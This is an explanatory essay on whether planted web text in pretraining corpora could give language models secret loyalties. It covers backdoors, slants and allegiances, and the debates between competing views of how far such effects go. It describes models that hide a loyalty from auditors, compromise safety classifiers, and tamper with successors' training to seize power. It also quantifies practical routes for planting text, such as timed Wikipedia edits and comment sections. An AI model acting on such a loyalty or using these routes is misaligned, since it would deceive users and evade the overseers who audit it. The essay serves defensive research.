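# Implanting allegiances in AI models through pretraining data

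## How language models are trained and what an allegiance in the weights would be

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The first and longest stage of a model's training uses an enormous collection of text called a corpus. Developers copy much of that text from the open web, where anybody can publish. An outsider could therefore plant text there, or a developer could select text, to give the finished model a lasting bias in favor of a state, a company or a person. Security researchers call such planted text poison. Researchers disagree about whether it could produce anything as strong as an allegiance, and about whether an allegiance would outlast the training that turns a raw model into a product. Much of that disagreement depends on how developers process web pages and train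 models on them.

### From web page to chatbot

Suppose a fictional country called Kestria has dammed a river, the country downstream objects, and a Kestrian news site publishes an article in English defending the dam.

Before any model can learn from the article, a crawler has to fetch it. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages. Its February 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.1 billion pages, including pages from 626 million addresses new to the archive, according to Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

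Most companies keep the next steps private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, published the data and code for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. They filtered out spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion. Then they removed exact copies, near-copies (keeping the most recently crawled one) and long passages that recurred from page to page, which left 9.7 billion. If a hundred sites had carried the Kestrian article word for word, about one copy would remain.

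Two classifiers, small programs that sort text, then labelled each document by topic (politics is one of 24) and gave it a quality score. The quality classifier was trained on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so the score measures how closely a page resembles those, not whether it is true. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. In the end, 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number, supplied 76% of a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A thousand-token article that was kept and appeared once would make up roughly one six-billionth of the corpus.

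Now pretraining begins. At every position in the text the model gives each possible next token a probability. The training software checks which token really follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. Formally, it minimises the average over all positions t of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the terms after the bar are the text before it. A token that the model was certain of costs 0. One to which it gave a chance of 1 in 100 costs about 4.6.

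The formula has no term for truth or approval. A model lowers its loss on the Kestrian article by predicting better what a Kestrian news site would print, and it lowers its loss on the downstream country's newspapers in the same way. It can therefore learn to write in Kestria's voice without taking Kestria's side.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. In a stage called midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked answers. They then trained it on long documents.

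Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

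Post-training is much smaller than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its RL step, using 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training, much of it spent on trial runs and testing. The post-training data are mainly mathematics, code, instruction-following and general conversation, so a dam in Kestria will rarely come up. Post-training could still erase the article's influence, because training on one kind of task can change behaviour on others.

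### Answers from the weights and answers from search

A finished chatbot can answer a user's question about the dam in two ways. The model can compose an answer from its weights alone, or the chatbot can search the web and place the pages it finds in the model's input. The second method, called retrieval, affects only that conversation and leaves the weights unchanged.

The companies use separate robots to collect training text and to retrieve pages for answering questions. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect possible training text, OAI-SearchBot for its search feature, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A site owner can allow one robot and block another, though OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site allows both. The Kestrian article could therefore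 reach the same chatbot twice, once in its training data and again when the chatbot retrieves pages to answer a question.

Damage from a bad source is much easier to undo in retrieval than in the weights. An operator can block the source from search, and the next answer won't draw on it. OpenAI's search takes about a day to register a change in a site's crawling permissions. Nobody can remove an article from the weights that way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI systems store information, describes what the weights hold as hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. A site that blocks ClaudeBot signals only that its future material should stay out of training.

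When a chatbot cites a Kestrian site, the citation shows that its search found the site but reveals little about its weights. To learn about the weights, a tester has to switch search off and ask the same question again.

### Belief, slant, backdoor, allegiance

The mildest effect planted text might have on a model is a false belief. For example, the model might generate the claim that a downstream country signed a treaty permitting a dam, when no such treaty exists. Anyone who looks for the treaty will catch the error.

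A slant is harder to detect, since every sentence in a slanted answer may be true. The model describes Kestria's government more warmly than it describes comparable governments, and it mentions the electricity before the flooded villages. A tester can find this only by comparing many answers about Kestria with answers about other countries. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment that provides direct evidence that text can create a slant. In it, continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

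A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, an engineer's AI assistant might work normally until a certain phrase appears in a document, then recommend a Kestrian state contractor. Whoever planted the backdoor chose both the phrase and the recommendation, so the model doesn't need a representation of Kestria's goals.

An allegiance would be a disposition to favour Kestria's interests across many situations, including ones that nobody foresaw when planting the text. The model might leave the best objection to the dam out of a briefing for the downstream country's foreign ministry, or steer a power company's contract in Kestria's favour. It would deny favouring Kestria if an auditor asked. The model would need information about who Kestria's rulers are and what they want, and the ability to recognise when their interests are at stake,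 choose an action that helps them, and predict whether anyone would notice. If Kestria were a real state, ordinary pretraining would already have supplied most of the knowledge, and the planted text would have to supply the disposition to favour it.

The order reflects how much the model must work out for itself, not strictly how much effort each takes to implant. Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that as few as 250 planted documents can install a simple backdoor, and a broad slant may well take more.

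An attempt to implant an allegiance could also produce a broader bias than intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which someone trains a model to favour one dictator on a few subjects, but the model comes to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the scheme. The essay argues that this probably won't be much of an obstacle, because experimenters have installed loyalties that stayed within their intended bounds. However, those experiments used fine-tuning, in which the attacker directly controls the training examples, and pretraining text gives an attacker much less control.

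### What counts as a secret loyalty

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one "whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor" without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the research organisation Forethought, also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally.

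The condition affects which real cases qualify. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, and xAI said it had not intended this. Grok 4 might qualify without the condition, but if xAI's account is true, the condition excludes it. A model that leans toward Kestria merely because Kestria publishes a great deal would also fall outside the stricter definition, however useful the lean might be to Kestria.

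Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty switches on, from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a continuous assessment of every situation. Action-space breadth is the range of actions the model may then take, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best. The Kestrian backdoor is narrow on both. A model that recommends the same Kestrian contractor to everyone who wants a dam has broad activation but a narrow action space. If a model helps Kestria however it can, but only after receiving a code phrase, its activation is narrow and its action space is broad. The full allegiance described above is broad on both.

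Existing demonstrations involve relatively narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models of three sizes to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only observe the models' behaviour seldom detected the loyalty, even when they knew who the principal was. This is good evidence that a narrow loyalty can go undetected, but it is little evidence about whether web text could create one.

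### Why the base model matters

Developers usually build several products from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues built three lines of models from Olmo 3 Base: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is for research on reinforcement learning. All three started with whatever the base had learned about Kestria. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes several coding models, including Composer 2 from the software company Cursor, whose developers also started from a finished base and trained it on hundreds of billions more tokens. An allegiance in a popular base could therefore spread to products whose makers never saw the planted text.

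Each of those later stages could also remove the allegiance. The LessWrong essay on secretly loyal AIs considers a loyalty inserted nine months into a year-long training run, which would then have to survive three more months of legitimate training. Its author concludes that the end of training is the best time for an attacker to insert a loyalty, and thinks that one planted earlier would need to make the model actively resist change. By that reasoning, pretraining is a poor time to start, despite its wide influence on the model. The essay describes a way around this problem once AI systems can train their own successors, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty by itself.

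### Who could put it there

Outsiders who publish text have the least control over what enters the training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines tools for sabotaging AI crawlers, points out that the operator of such a tool controls only what its own web address serves. The corpus builder controls crawling, filtering, deduplication and final selection. But outsiders do not need their own site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections, where strangers can often post, on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. A table of attackers in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists poisoning public datasets as a route for terrorists only. For states, it lists network intrusion, recruited insiders and compromised suppliers. An attacker with that kind of access has less reason to rely on a crawler picking up planted text.

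States can also influence training data without a break-in. A government that dominates the media in a language shapes what any crawler will find in that language, even if it has never considered AI. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual European model, notes that Russian web text on politically sensitive topics is disproportionately likely to carry the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Some state-aligned publishing also targets other countries, as with the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites.

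The team behind TildeOpen responded by filtering Russian state propaganda out of its corpus. That decision shows that developers hold most of the power, because they choose the corpus. A developer who can remove one government's material can as easily leave it in or add more, and people outside the company would have trouble telling. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. Of the 27 releases that offered their weights for download but little access to how they were made, 23 adequately disclosed how much text went into pretraining. Only one adequately disclosed the public datasets it used, and none adequately disclosed the mix of subject areas.

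## Three views of what pretraining text can implant

Outsiders see very little of companies' pretraining data, so people who study planted text argue largely from small experiments and general ideas about how training works. They hold three main views. The persistence view is that a small amount of planted text can change a model, and that developers can't rely on later training to undo the change. The preparation view is that pretraining gives a model knowledge while later training determines how it behaves, so planted text can at most make a later attack easier. The volume view is that covert planting matters less than the enormous amount of text published openly in languages whose media a government controls. A researcher can hold parts of more than one view.

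### The persistence view

An outsider can get text into a corpus, for example through the comment sections that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined. Very little text may be enough, since the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used worked on models with up to 13 billion weights. Later training then leaves the planted behaviour in place. If all of this is true, a developer has to keep planted text out of the corpus, because there will be no good opportunity to deal with it later.

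The claim about later training is the least obvious part, but there is a simple argument for it in the case of backdoors. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor won't have post-training examples that contain its trigger, so nothing in that stage directly discourages the planted response. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger either. Experiments with backdoors and similar attacks fit this argument. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four attacks measurably outlasted post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor survived SFT, DPO and RL, and survived more strongly in larger models.

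The argument is much weaker for an allegiance. A model with a constant loyalty would behave differently on many ordinary inputs, including some in post-training, so training could gradually remove the loyalty even if nobody had noticed it. A loyalty that affects only conversations about Kestria would be harder to remove because post-training data will rarely mention Kestria, though they may contain many examples of honest and even-handed advice.

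The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, states the persistence view most boldly in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It contrasts propaganda that a chatbot retrieves, which an operator can block, with propaganda in the weights, which according to DFRLab can be fixed only by a full and extremely expensive retraining. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as evidence that an attacker would need very little text.

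That goes further than the evidence. Souly and colleagues installed a simple response to a trigger, whereas a propagandist wants to shift a model's answers to ordinary questions, which may take far more text. It also isn't clear what would count as fixing a slant. A developer who notices one can train the model to answer differently, which costs much less than starting again, but that training might only hide the slant. DFRLab's researchers tested a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because they think chatbot training obscures what a model learned before.

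DFRLab also reports evidence against easy contamination. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce the site's text, so a page can reach the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model.

### Forethought's threat model

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a planted loyalty could lead to disaster. This rough research note covers attacks by foreign hackers, a company's own employees, misaligned AI systems (ones with goals their developers didn't intend), and combinations of these. The author thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. At that point, a company's models can do most of the work of building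 its next models.

The author worries most about three attacks:

- A model pursues its principal's interests all the time, with no trigger. While doing the company's research, it tampers with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most advanced systems serve the same principal, and they seize power.
- A model has the same kind of loyalty, but it stays dormant until the model reads a password. An insider introduces the password once AI does nearly all of the research, and copies of the model pass it to one another.
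- A password switches off the model's safety training without making it loyal to anyone. An insider then uses the unrestricted model to build a loyalty into future models. The author finds this a lot less worrying than a planted loyalty, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

How well a company could defend itself depends on its security. Under the note's Plan A, the company stops anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the model trained on. Plan B leaves out the record, and the author expects it to be insufficient eventually. Under Plan C, the company only runs audits. In January 2026, the author suspected that leading companies were at Plan C. If so, the easiest attack would be to swap in a different model rather than poison the data. Data poisoning becomes the main danger only after a company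 has blocked simpler attacks.

Forethought's note says that removing a loyalty through further training is an unsolved problem. One suggestion is for developers to implant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that the attacker's unknown password stops working too. The note therefore supports the claim that developers can't rely on later training, but only because nobody has yet shown that a method works. The attackers it considers may also be able to add data at any stage of training, which someone posting on the web can't do. The note gives good reasons to worry about secret loyalties, but little support for the idea that web text alone could create one.

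The strongest evidence against the persistence view would be that ordinary post-training reliably removed the effects of planted text, even when the developer knew nothing about it. The evidence would be stronger still if removal worked better in larger models.

### The preparation view

A model can learn to predict how a loyal agent would behave without behaving that way itself. In a February 2026 LessWrong post, Joe Kwon, lead author of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, accepted as a reasonable starting point that planted pretraining text probably couldn't make a model secretly loyal by itself. Kwon thought an attacker could still use such text to prepare a model for poisoned data in post-training.

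Suppose an attacker wants a model to serve Kestria's president. If the base model has never encountered Kestria, the post-training data must teach it who the president is, what the president wants, how a loyal agent would act, and that the model itself should act that way. That takes many examples, and a reviewer could easily see their purpose. If pretraining has already taught the first three, the attacker needs fewer examples and can make them less explicit. A reviewer who looked at the pretraining text and the later examples separately might find nothing alarming in either. Pretraining text may also get less scrutiny per document because there is so much of it.

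Someone still has to carry out the later stage. *AI Integrity* notes that companies keep most post-training data private, so poisoning that data usually requires inside access, although an outsider might influence a model that learns from users' ratings. If the preparation view is right, a government without such access would gain little from flooding the web with text, while one that already had someone inside the company would mainly lower its chance of getting caught.

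For a well-known principal, the preparation may be unnecessary. A reader of another of Kwon's February posts pointed out that models already know what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would act. The reader added that the web is full of advertisers, influencers and propagandists who try to hide their biases, so base models should have learned that pattern too. Kwon replied that the difficulty is getting a model to actually pursue the principal's interests. That reply defends the distinction between knowledge and loyalty well, but it makes planted text look less useful, because text that supplies only knowledge would add little to what the model already knows.

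Kwon answers that planted text could go beyond facts about the principal and portray in detail how a loyal agent reasons and acts. Kwon also leaves open whether enough vivid, consistent descriptions like these could give a model some inclination to act as described. If they could, the preparation and persistence views would differ much less.

*Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), another LessWrong essay, is more sceptical. It rates pretraining poisoning as a low-plausibility way to instil a secret loyalty, below several kinds of post-training attack. It argues that later training might accidentally remove the loyalty, that inserting it early gives the developer more chances to discover it, and that a model is too weak during pretraining to adopt a sophisticated loyalty. The essay tentatively supposes that such a loyalty would take a hundred times as much poison as a simple backdoor, or about 0.01%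 of the corpus. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be roughly 590 million tokens, which would be hard to get past a filter.

*AI Integrity* expresses similar doubts. It calls pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because attackers can't control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. It adds that a sophisticated loyalty may require precise changes.

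However, a model's inability to scheme when it reads the planted text may not offer much protection. *Secretly Loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model that picks up a basic loyalty early, becomes capable enough to reflect on its own goals, and then develops the loyalty into a deliberate strategy. *AI Integrity* also says that a poisoning technique that creates only a simple bias in today's models could create scheming in more capable ones. Both suggestions are speculative.

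### Safety classifiers that share a base

Kwon's post raises a further worry, that a single campaign of planted text could make both a chatbot and its safety classifier easier to corrupt. Many companies run safety classifiers, which read what goes into a chatbot or comes out of it and flag or block anything that looks dangerous. Developers often make a classifier by fine-tuning the same base model that the chatbot came from. If planted text has prepared that base model for a later attack, the classifier is prepared too, and a small amount of poison in its own training data might be enough to make it overlook certain things.

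Kwon presents this as an idea to investigate, not a developed argument. Whether it holds depends on how much of what the base learned from planted text remains after a developer turns it into a classifier, and nobody has measured that. The research agenda by Kwon and colleagues cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to install a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that testers could miss it. Because the poison was in the classifier's fine-tuning data, the experiment shows that classifiers are vulnerable but not that a shared base makes them more vulnerable. Forethought's summary of the agenda lists whether backdoors survive classifier training as a question for future research.

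*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends having models from several companies check one another's work, on the grounds that a single principal is unlikely to penetrate every company at once. That reasoning suits attacks by insiders and hackers, but planting text on the web doesn't require penetrating a company. If several companies draw on Common Crawl, the same planted documents could end up in the training data for all of their base models, making a monitor from another company less independent than it looked.

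### How to test the preparation view

Kwon proposes two tests. In the first, researchers would compare attacks on post-training with and without earlier pretraining on the relevant concepts. They would measure how much poisoned data each attack needed, how robust the resulting behaviour was, and how hard the data was for auditors to flag. In the second, they would give a model detailed plans or loyal characters during pretraining, then test how innocuous later data could be and still bring out those plans or characters. If the prepared model needed just as much poison as the unprepared one, and the poison was just as obvious, planted text would not have the one effect that the preparation view attributes to it. Kwon and colleagues still list preparation through pretraining among the attacks whose feasibility researchers need to investigate.

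The view could also underestimate planted text. The strongest evidence against it would be a finished model whose behaviour changed even though the text was planted only in pretraining and the post-training was clean. Researchers have already seen this in some cases. *Alignment Pretraining* found that tendencies from pretraining still influenced models after SFT and DPO, and Hu and colleagues found that planted documents stating a rule usually worked better than documents demonstrating the behaviour.

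A defender of the preparation view can reply that following one planted rule is very different from pursuing somebody's interests, and that the narrow loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Those are fair points about allegiances, but the general claim that pretraining supplies only knowledge already looks too strong.

### The volume view

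On the volume view, pretraining text can implant an allegiance without an attacker if a government controls what people can publish in the national language. Seven social scientists argue for this view in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority that summarises their paper in *Nature*.

The argument is that state control changes the available text, which changes the training corpus, which changes what the model tells people. The researchers have some evidence for each step. In a typical corpus drawn from Common Crawl, Chinese state-produced news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia. When they trained a model on more state-coordinated text, its answers became more favourable to the government. In an audit of 38 countries, the less open a country's media were, the more ChatGPT's answers in the national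 language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English.

The researchers acknowledge that none of their studies proves the whole claim, because companies don't reveal what their models trained on. They also warn that recently added text tends to have outsized influence, so the training experiment may exaggerate the effect. The differences between languages could also have other causes, such as developers putting less effort into post-training in Turkmen than in English. Still, the volume view has an advantage over the other two because it tries to explain a tilt that researchers have already measured in products people use.

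The tilt may be unintentional. The team has no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though it expects them to try in future if they aren't already doing so. An unintended tilt is not a secret loyalty, but it could easily matter more than a backdoor because it affects everyone who asks a political question in that language.

Studies of chatbots that search the web also suggest that open publishing matters more than covert networks. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined AI answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated the citations to hostile-state sources, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them.

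Some people who think the supply of text matters most emphasise what is missing from it. When reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, a chatbot may find only unreliable pages about it, a situation called a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from a group that studies online disinformation, reports that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers on such subjects. Reliable outlets seldom write about events that never happened, so anyone who invents an event can create a data void and needs only a few pages to fill it. This explanation is therefore compatible with small, deliberate campaigns as well as with the accidental effects of censorship.

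The evidence for data voids is less clear than that figure suggests. GDI built its questions around subjects with data voids, so its results can't show whether the models do better on other subjects. In Latvia, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet without repeating a falsehood, and the answers about Latvia were generally factual. But a lack of reliable coverage can't be the main reason those chatbots cited Russian state media. Both studies also concern retrieval, so neither shows that gaps in coverage have the same effect on a model's weights.

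The volume view would be hardest to defend if a few hundred planted documents could shift a model's general attitude towards a government, without a trigger and despite a normal amount of other text about that government in the corpus. It would also be hard to defend if developers removed state media from a corpus and the resulting model favoured the government just as much.

### Questions that divide the views

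- Can outsiders get text through a developer's filters and into the corpus? The persistence view depends on this when the attacker is an outsider. A government that dominates a whole language can afford to lose most of what it publishes.
- Does the effect of planted text depend on the number of documents or on their share of the corpus? If a fixed number is enough, small covert campaigns can work even as corpora grow. If the share matters, a government with a national press at its disposal has a huge advantage.
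- Can reading about a behaviour make a model behave that way? The preparation view needs the answer to be no, or at least not much.
- Does planted behaviour survive fine-tuning and safety training? For allegiances, the important cases are those with no fixed trigger to keep the behaviour out of the way of later training.
- When post-training makes a slanted model sound neutral, has the slant gone? DFRLab's claim about retraining assumes that it hasn't.
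- How much of the political tilt in existing models comes from state-controlled media, and how much from other differences between languages?
- How much text from the Pravda network have web crawls collected, and do chatbots repeat its claims from their weights or from live search? If search is responsible, blocking the network's sites would do a great deal of good, and the persistence view would lose its best-known supposed example.
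- What could a developer or a government achieve by choosing the training text itself? A developer doesn't have to get past anyone's filters, and can also control the later training that might otherwise undo the effect.
- Could anyone find an implanted allegiance by checking the training text or the finished model? In January 2026 Forethought thought that auditors who could only observe a model's behaviour would probably catch a secret loyalty. A few months later, auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments mostly failed to detect even narrow ones.

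## Whether outsiders can get text into a training corpus

For years, most researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and they examined the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found weaknesses in ten popular image datasets and in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training.

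### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some addresses were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. Anyone who bought such a domain could put a different picture at the listed address, and people who downloaded the dataset afterwards would receive it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images.

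The researchers bought several domains to count the downloads, but served only error messages. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added digital fingerprints of the original images so that users could reject altered ones. Common Crawl doesn't have this particular weakness because it stores the content of each page when its crawler visits, so buying a lapsed domain doesn't change the archived copies.

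Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers complete copies, called snapshots, which for English appear twice a month. Articles were copied on a predictable schedule, so someone could edit an article shortly before its turn and get the change into the snapshot. The change would stay there even after an editor had removed it from the live page. Without this timing, a planted sentence would usually be gone before the article was copied, because editors often undo vandalism within minutes.

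Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records of edits and reversals that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but the estimate assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

An attack on 6.5% of Wikipedia reaches more of a corpus when Wikipedia makes up more of it. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for an earlier OLMo model, so the attack would reach about 0.28% of that corpus (they report 0.27%), more than the 0.1% they used in their own poisoning experiments. Ettinger and colleagues report that Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus, so the same attack would reach less than 0.003%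 of it. The Olmo 3 team also used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, which would not have included edits timed for a later snapshot.

Even that small percentage would be about 275,000 documents, so Wikipedia is still a promising way to plant text if the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

### Planted comments and the HALFLIFE estimate

In July 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would end up in a corpus. The method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

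P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it)

The researchers took the first probability, 0.034, from the share of pages with comments in their Common Crawl sample.

To avoid interfering with real websites, the researchers did the rest of the work on saved copies. They replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair, and ran the program that the Olmo 3 team used to separate a page's text from its menus and code. The program kept the planted text 71.9% of the time.

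Then they applied the Olmo 3 filters. The basic rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language checks 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of the remainder, or 5.5% overall. The whole calculation is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.) An attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the finished corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

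This exaggerates the work in one way, because nearly all of those attempts would fail immediately on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to leave only about 6,300 comments.

In other ways the estimate overstates an attacker's chances. Some pages display comments but don't let people post without an account. In a separate count, the researchers found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) had forms that people could use without one. If the same proportion held in the main sample, an attacker without accounts would have a 0.03% chance per page and would have to try about 820,000 pages. The researchers also couldn't detect server-side protections against automated posting. And their sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages a future crawl will visit.

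The target of 250 may be wrong as well. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) installed the backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* with documents averaging 1,680 tokens. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about a thirtieth as long, and it shares its page with other people's writing. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would install a backdoor. The HALFLIFE researchers found that planted comments shifted the preferences of small models, though much less after fine-tuning. However, they measured the poison as a share of the corpus rather than as a number of comments.

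The paper also compares its 0.13% result with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the Olmo 3 team drew its corpus. The researchers conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. This holds only if an attacker tries every page that Common Crawl visits, because 0.13% is the chance of success per page. An attacker who made 190,000 attempts would get comments into 250 of nearly ten billion documents, or one in 40 million. The comparison shows that comment sections offer a lot of room for planted text, but it is not a forecast of how much of a corpus someone could capture.

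### Why advertisements don't work

Text in online advertisements seems not to reach Common Crawl, although anyone with money can place it on thousands of sites. Common Crawl's crawler saves each page without running the code that fetches the advertisements. The HALFLIFE team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a visitor's browser fills after the page loads.

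Some other crawlers do run that code, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, usually with a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, all of it automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code. The test excluded sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve. A government that pays newspapers to run its articles might still get them into a corpus.

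### What filters and rewriting remove

The planted comments survived the filters almost as often as the real comments they replaced (5.5% against 7.2%). Such filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words seldom change a page's score much. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Most planted comments disappeared because the filters rejected the pages they were on, and an attacker can do little to prevent that by rewording a comment.

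All of this is simulation, but deliberately planted text has also reached a real corpus. Some opponents of AI run tools that serve bad text to crawlers. One, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense. Another, Poison Fountain, produces text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* checked eight sites that people on Reddit had identified as running such tools. Common Crawl had archived 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026.

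The researchers searched FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, for pages from the Nepenthes maze to see whether any had also passed a developer's filters. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 maze pages, one of which was in FineWeb. That rate is close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed when the researchers ran FineWeb's filters themselves. So an outsider can get text into a corpus that developers use, although in this case the text was gibberish and the outsider controlled the whole site.

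How much text gets through depends heavily on the filters. Poison Fountain's text survived 0.1% of the time under one public set of filters, 13.0% under FineWeb's and 50.8% under a third. HALFLIFE's figure of 5.5% comes from the Olmo 3 filters alone, so the figure for another company could be many times higher or lower.

Like the Olmo 3 quality score, these filters don't measure truth. The researchers read a sample of Poison Fountain's text and found errors in 70% of the documents. Yet the quality classifier from the strictest set of filters rated 43% of the service's text good enough to keep, compared with 11% of real English pages from the crawl. Poison Fountain's text mostly reads like technical documentation, which may explain the high scores. A developer who wanted to keep out a fluent defence of the Kestrian dam would have to look for propaganda specifically, as the team behind TildeOpen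 did.

Developers sometimes also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to planted text, the HALFLIFE team inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph:

- Random characters following a trigger survived in 1.2% of the documents.
- Text that repeated an instruction word for word after a trigger survived in 1.0%.
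- Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70%, but the trigger that accompanied them survived in only 6.7%.
- Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against crude backdoors, including the kind that Souly and colleagues installed, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. It does little against opinions, such as a preference for one country, because a faithful paraphrase of a biased claim is still biased. However, the experiment covered only short comparisons and a single rewriting model, so a longer political argument might survive rewriting better or worse.

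### Smaller languages and open corpora

Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The share of articles an attacker could alter ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias change less between snapshots and take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more accurately when each article will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, an early example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

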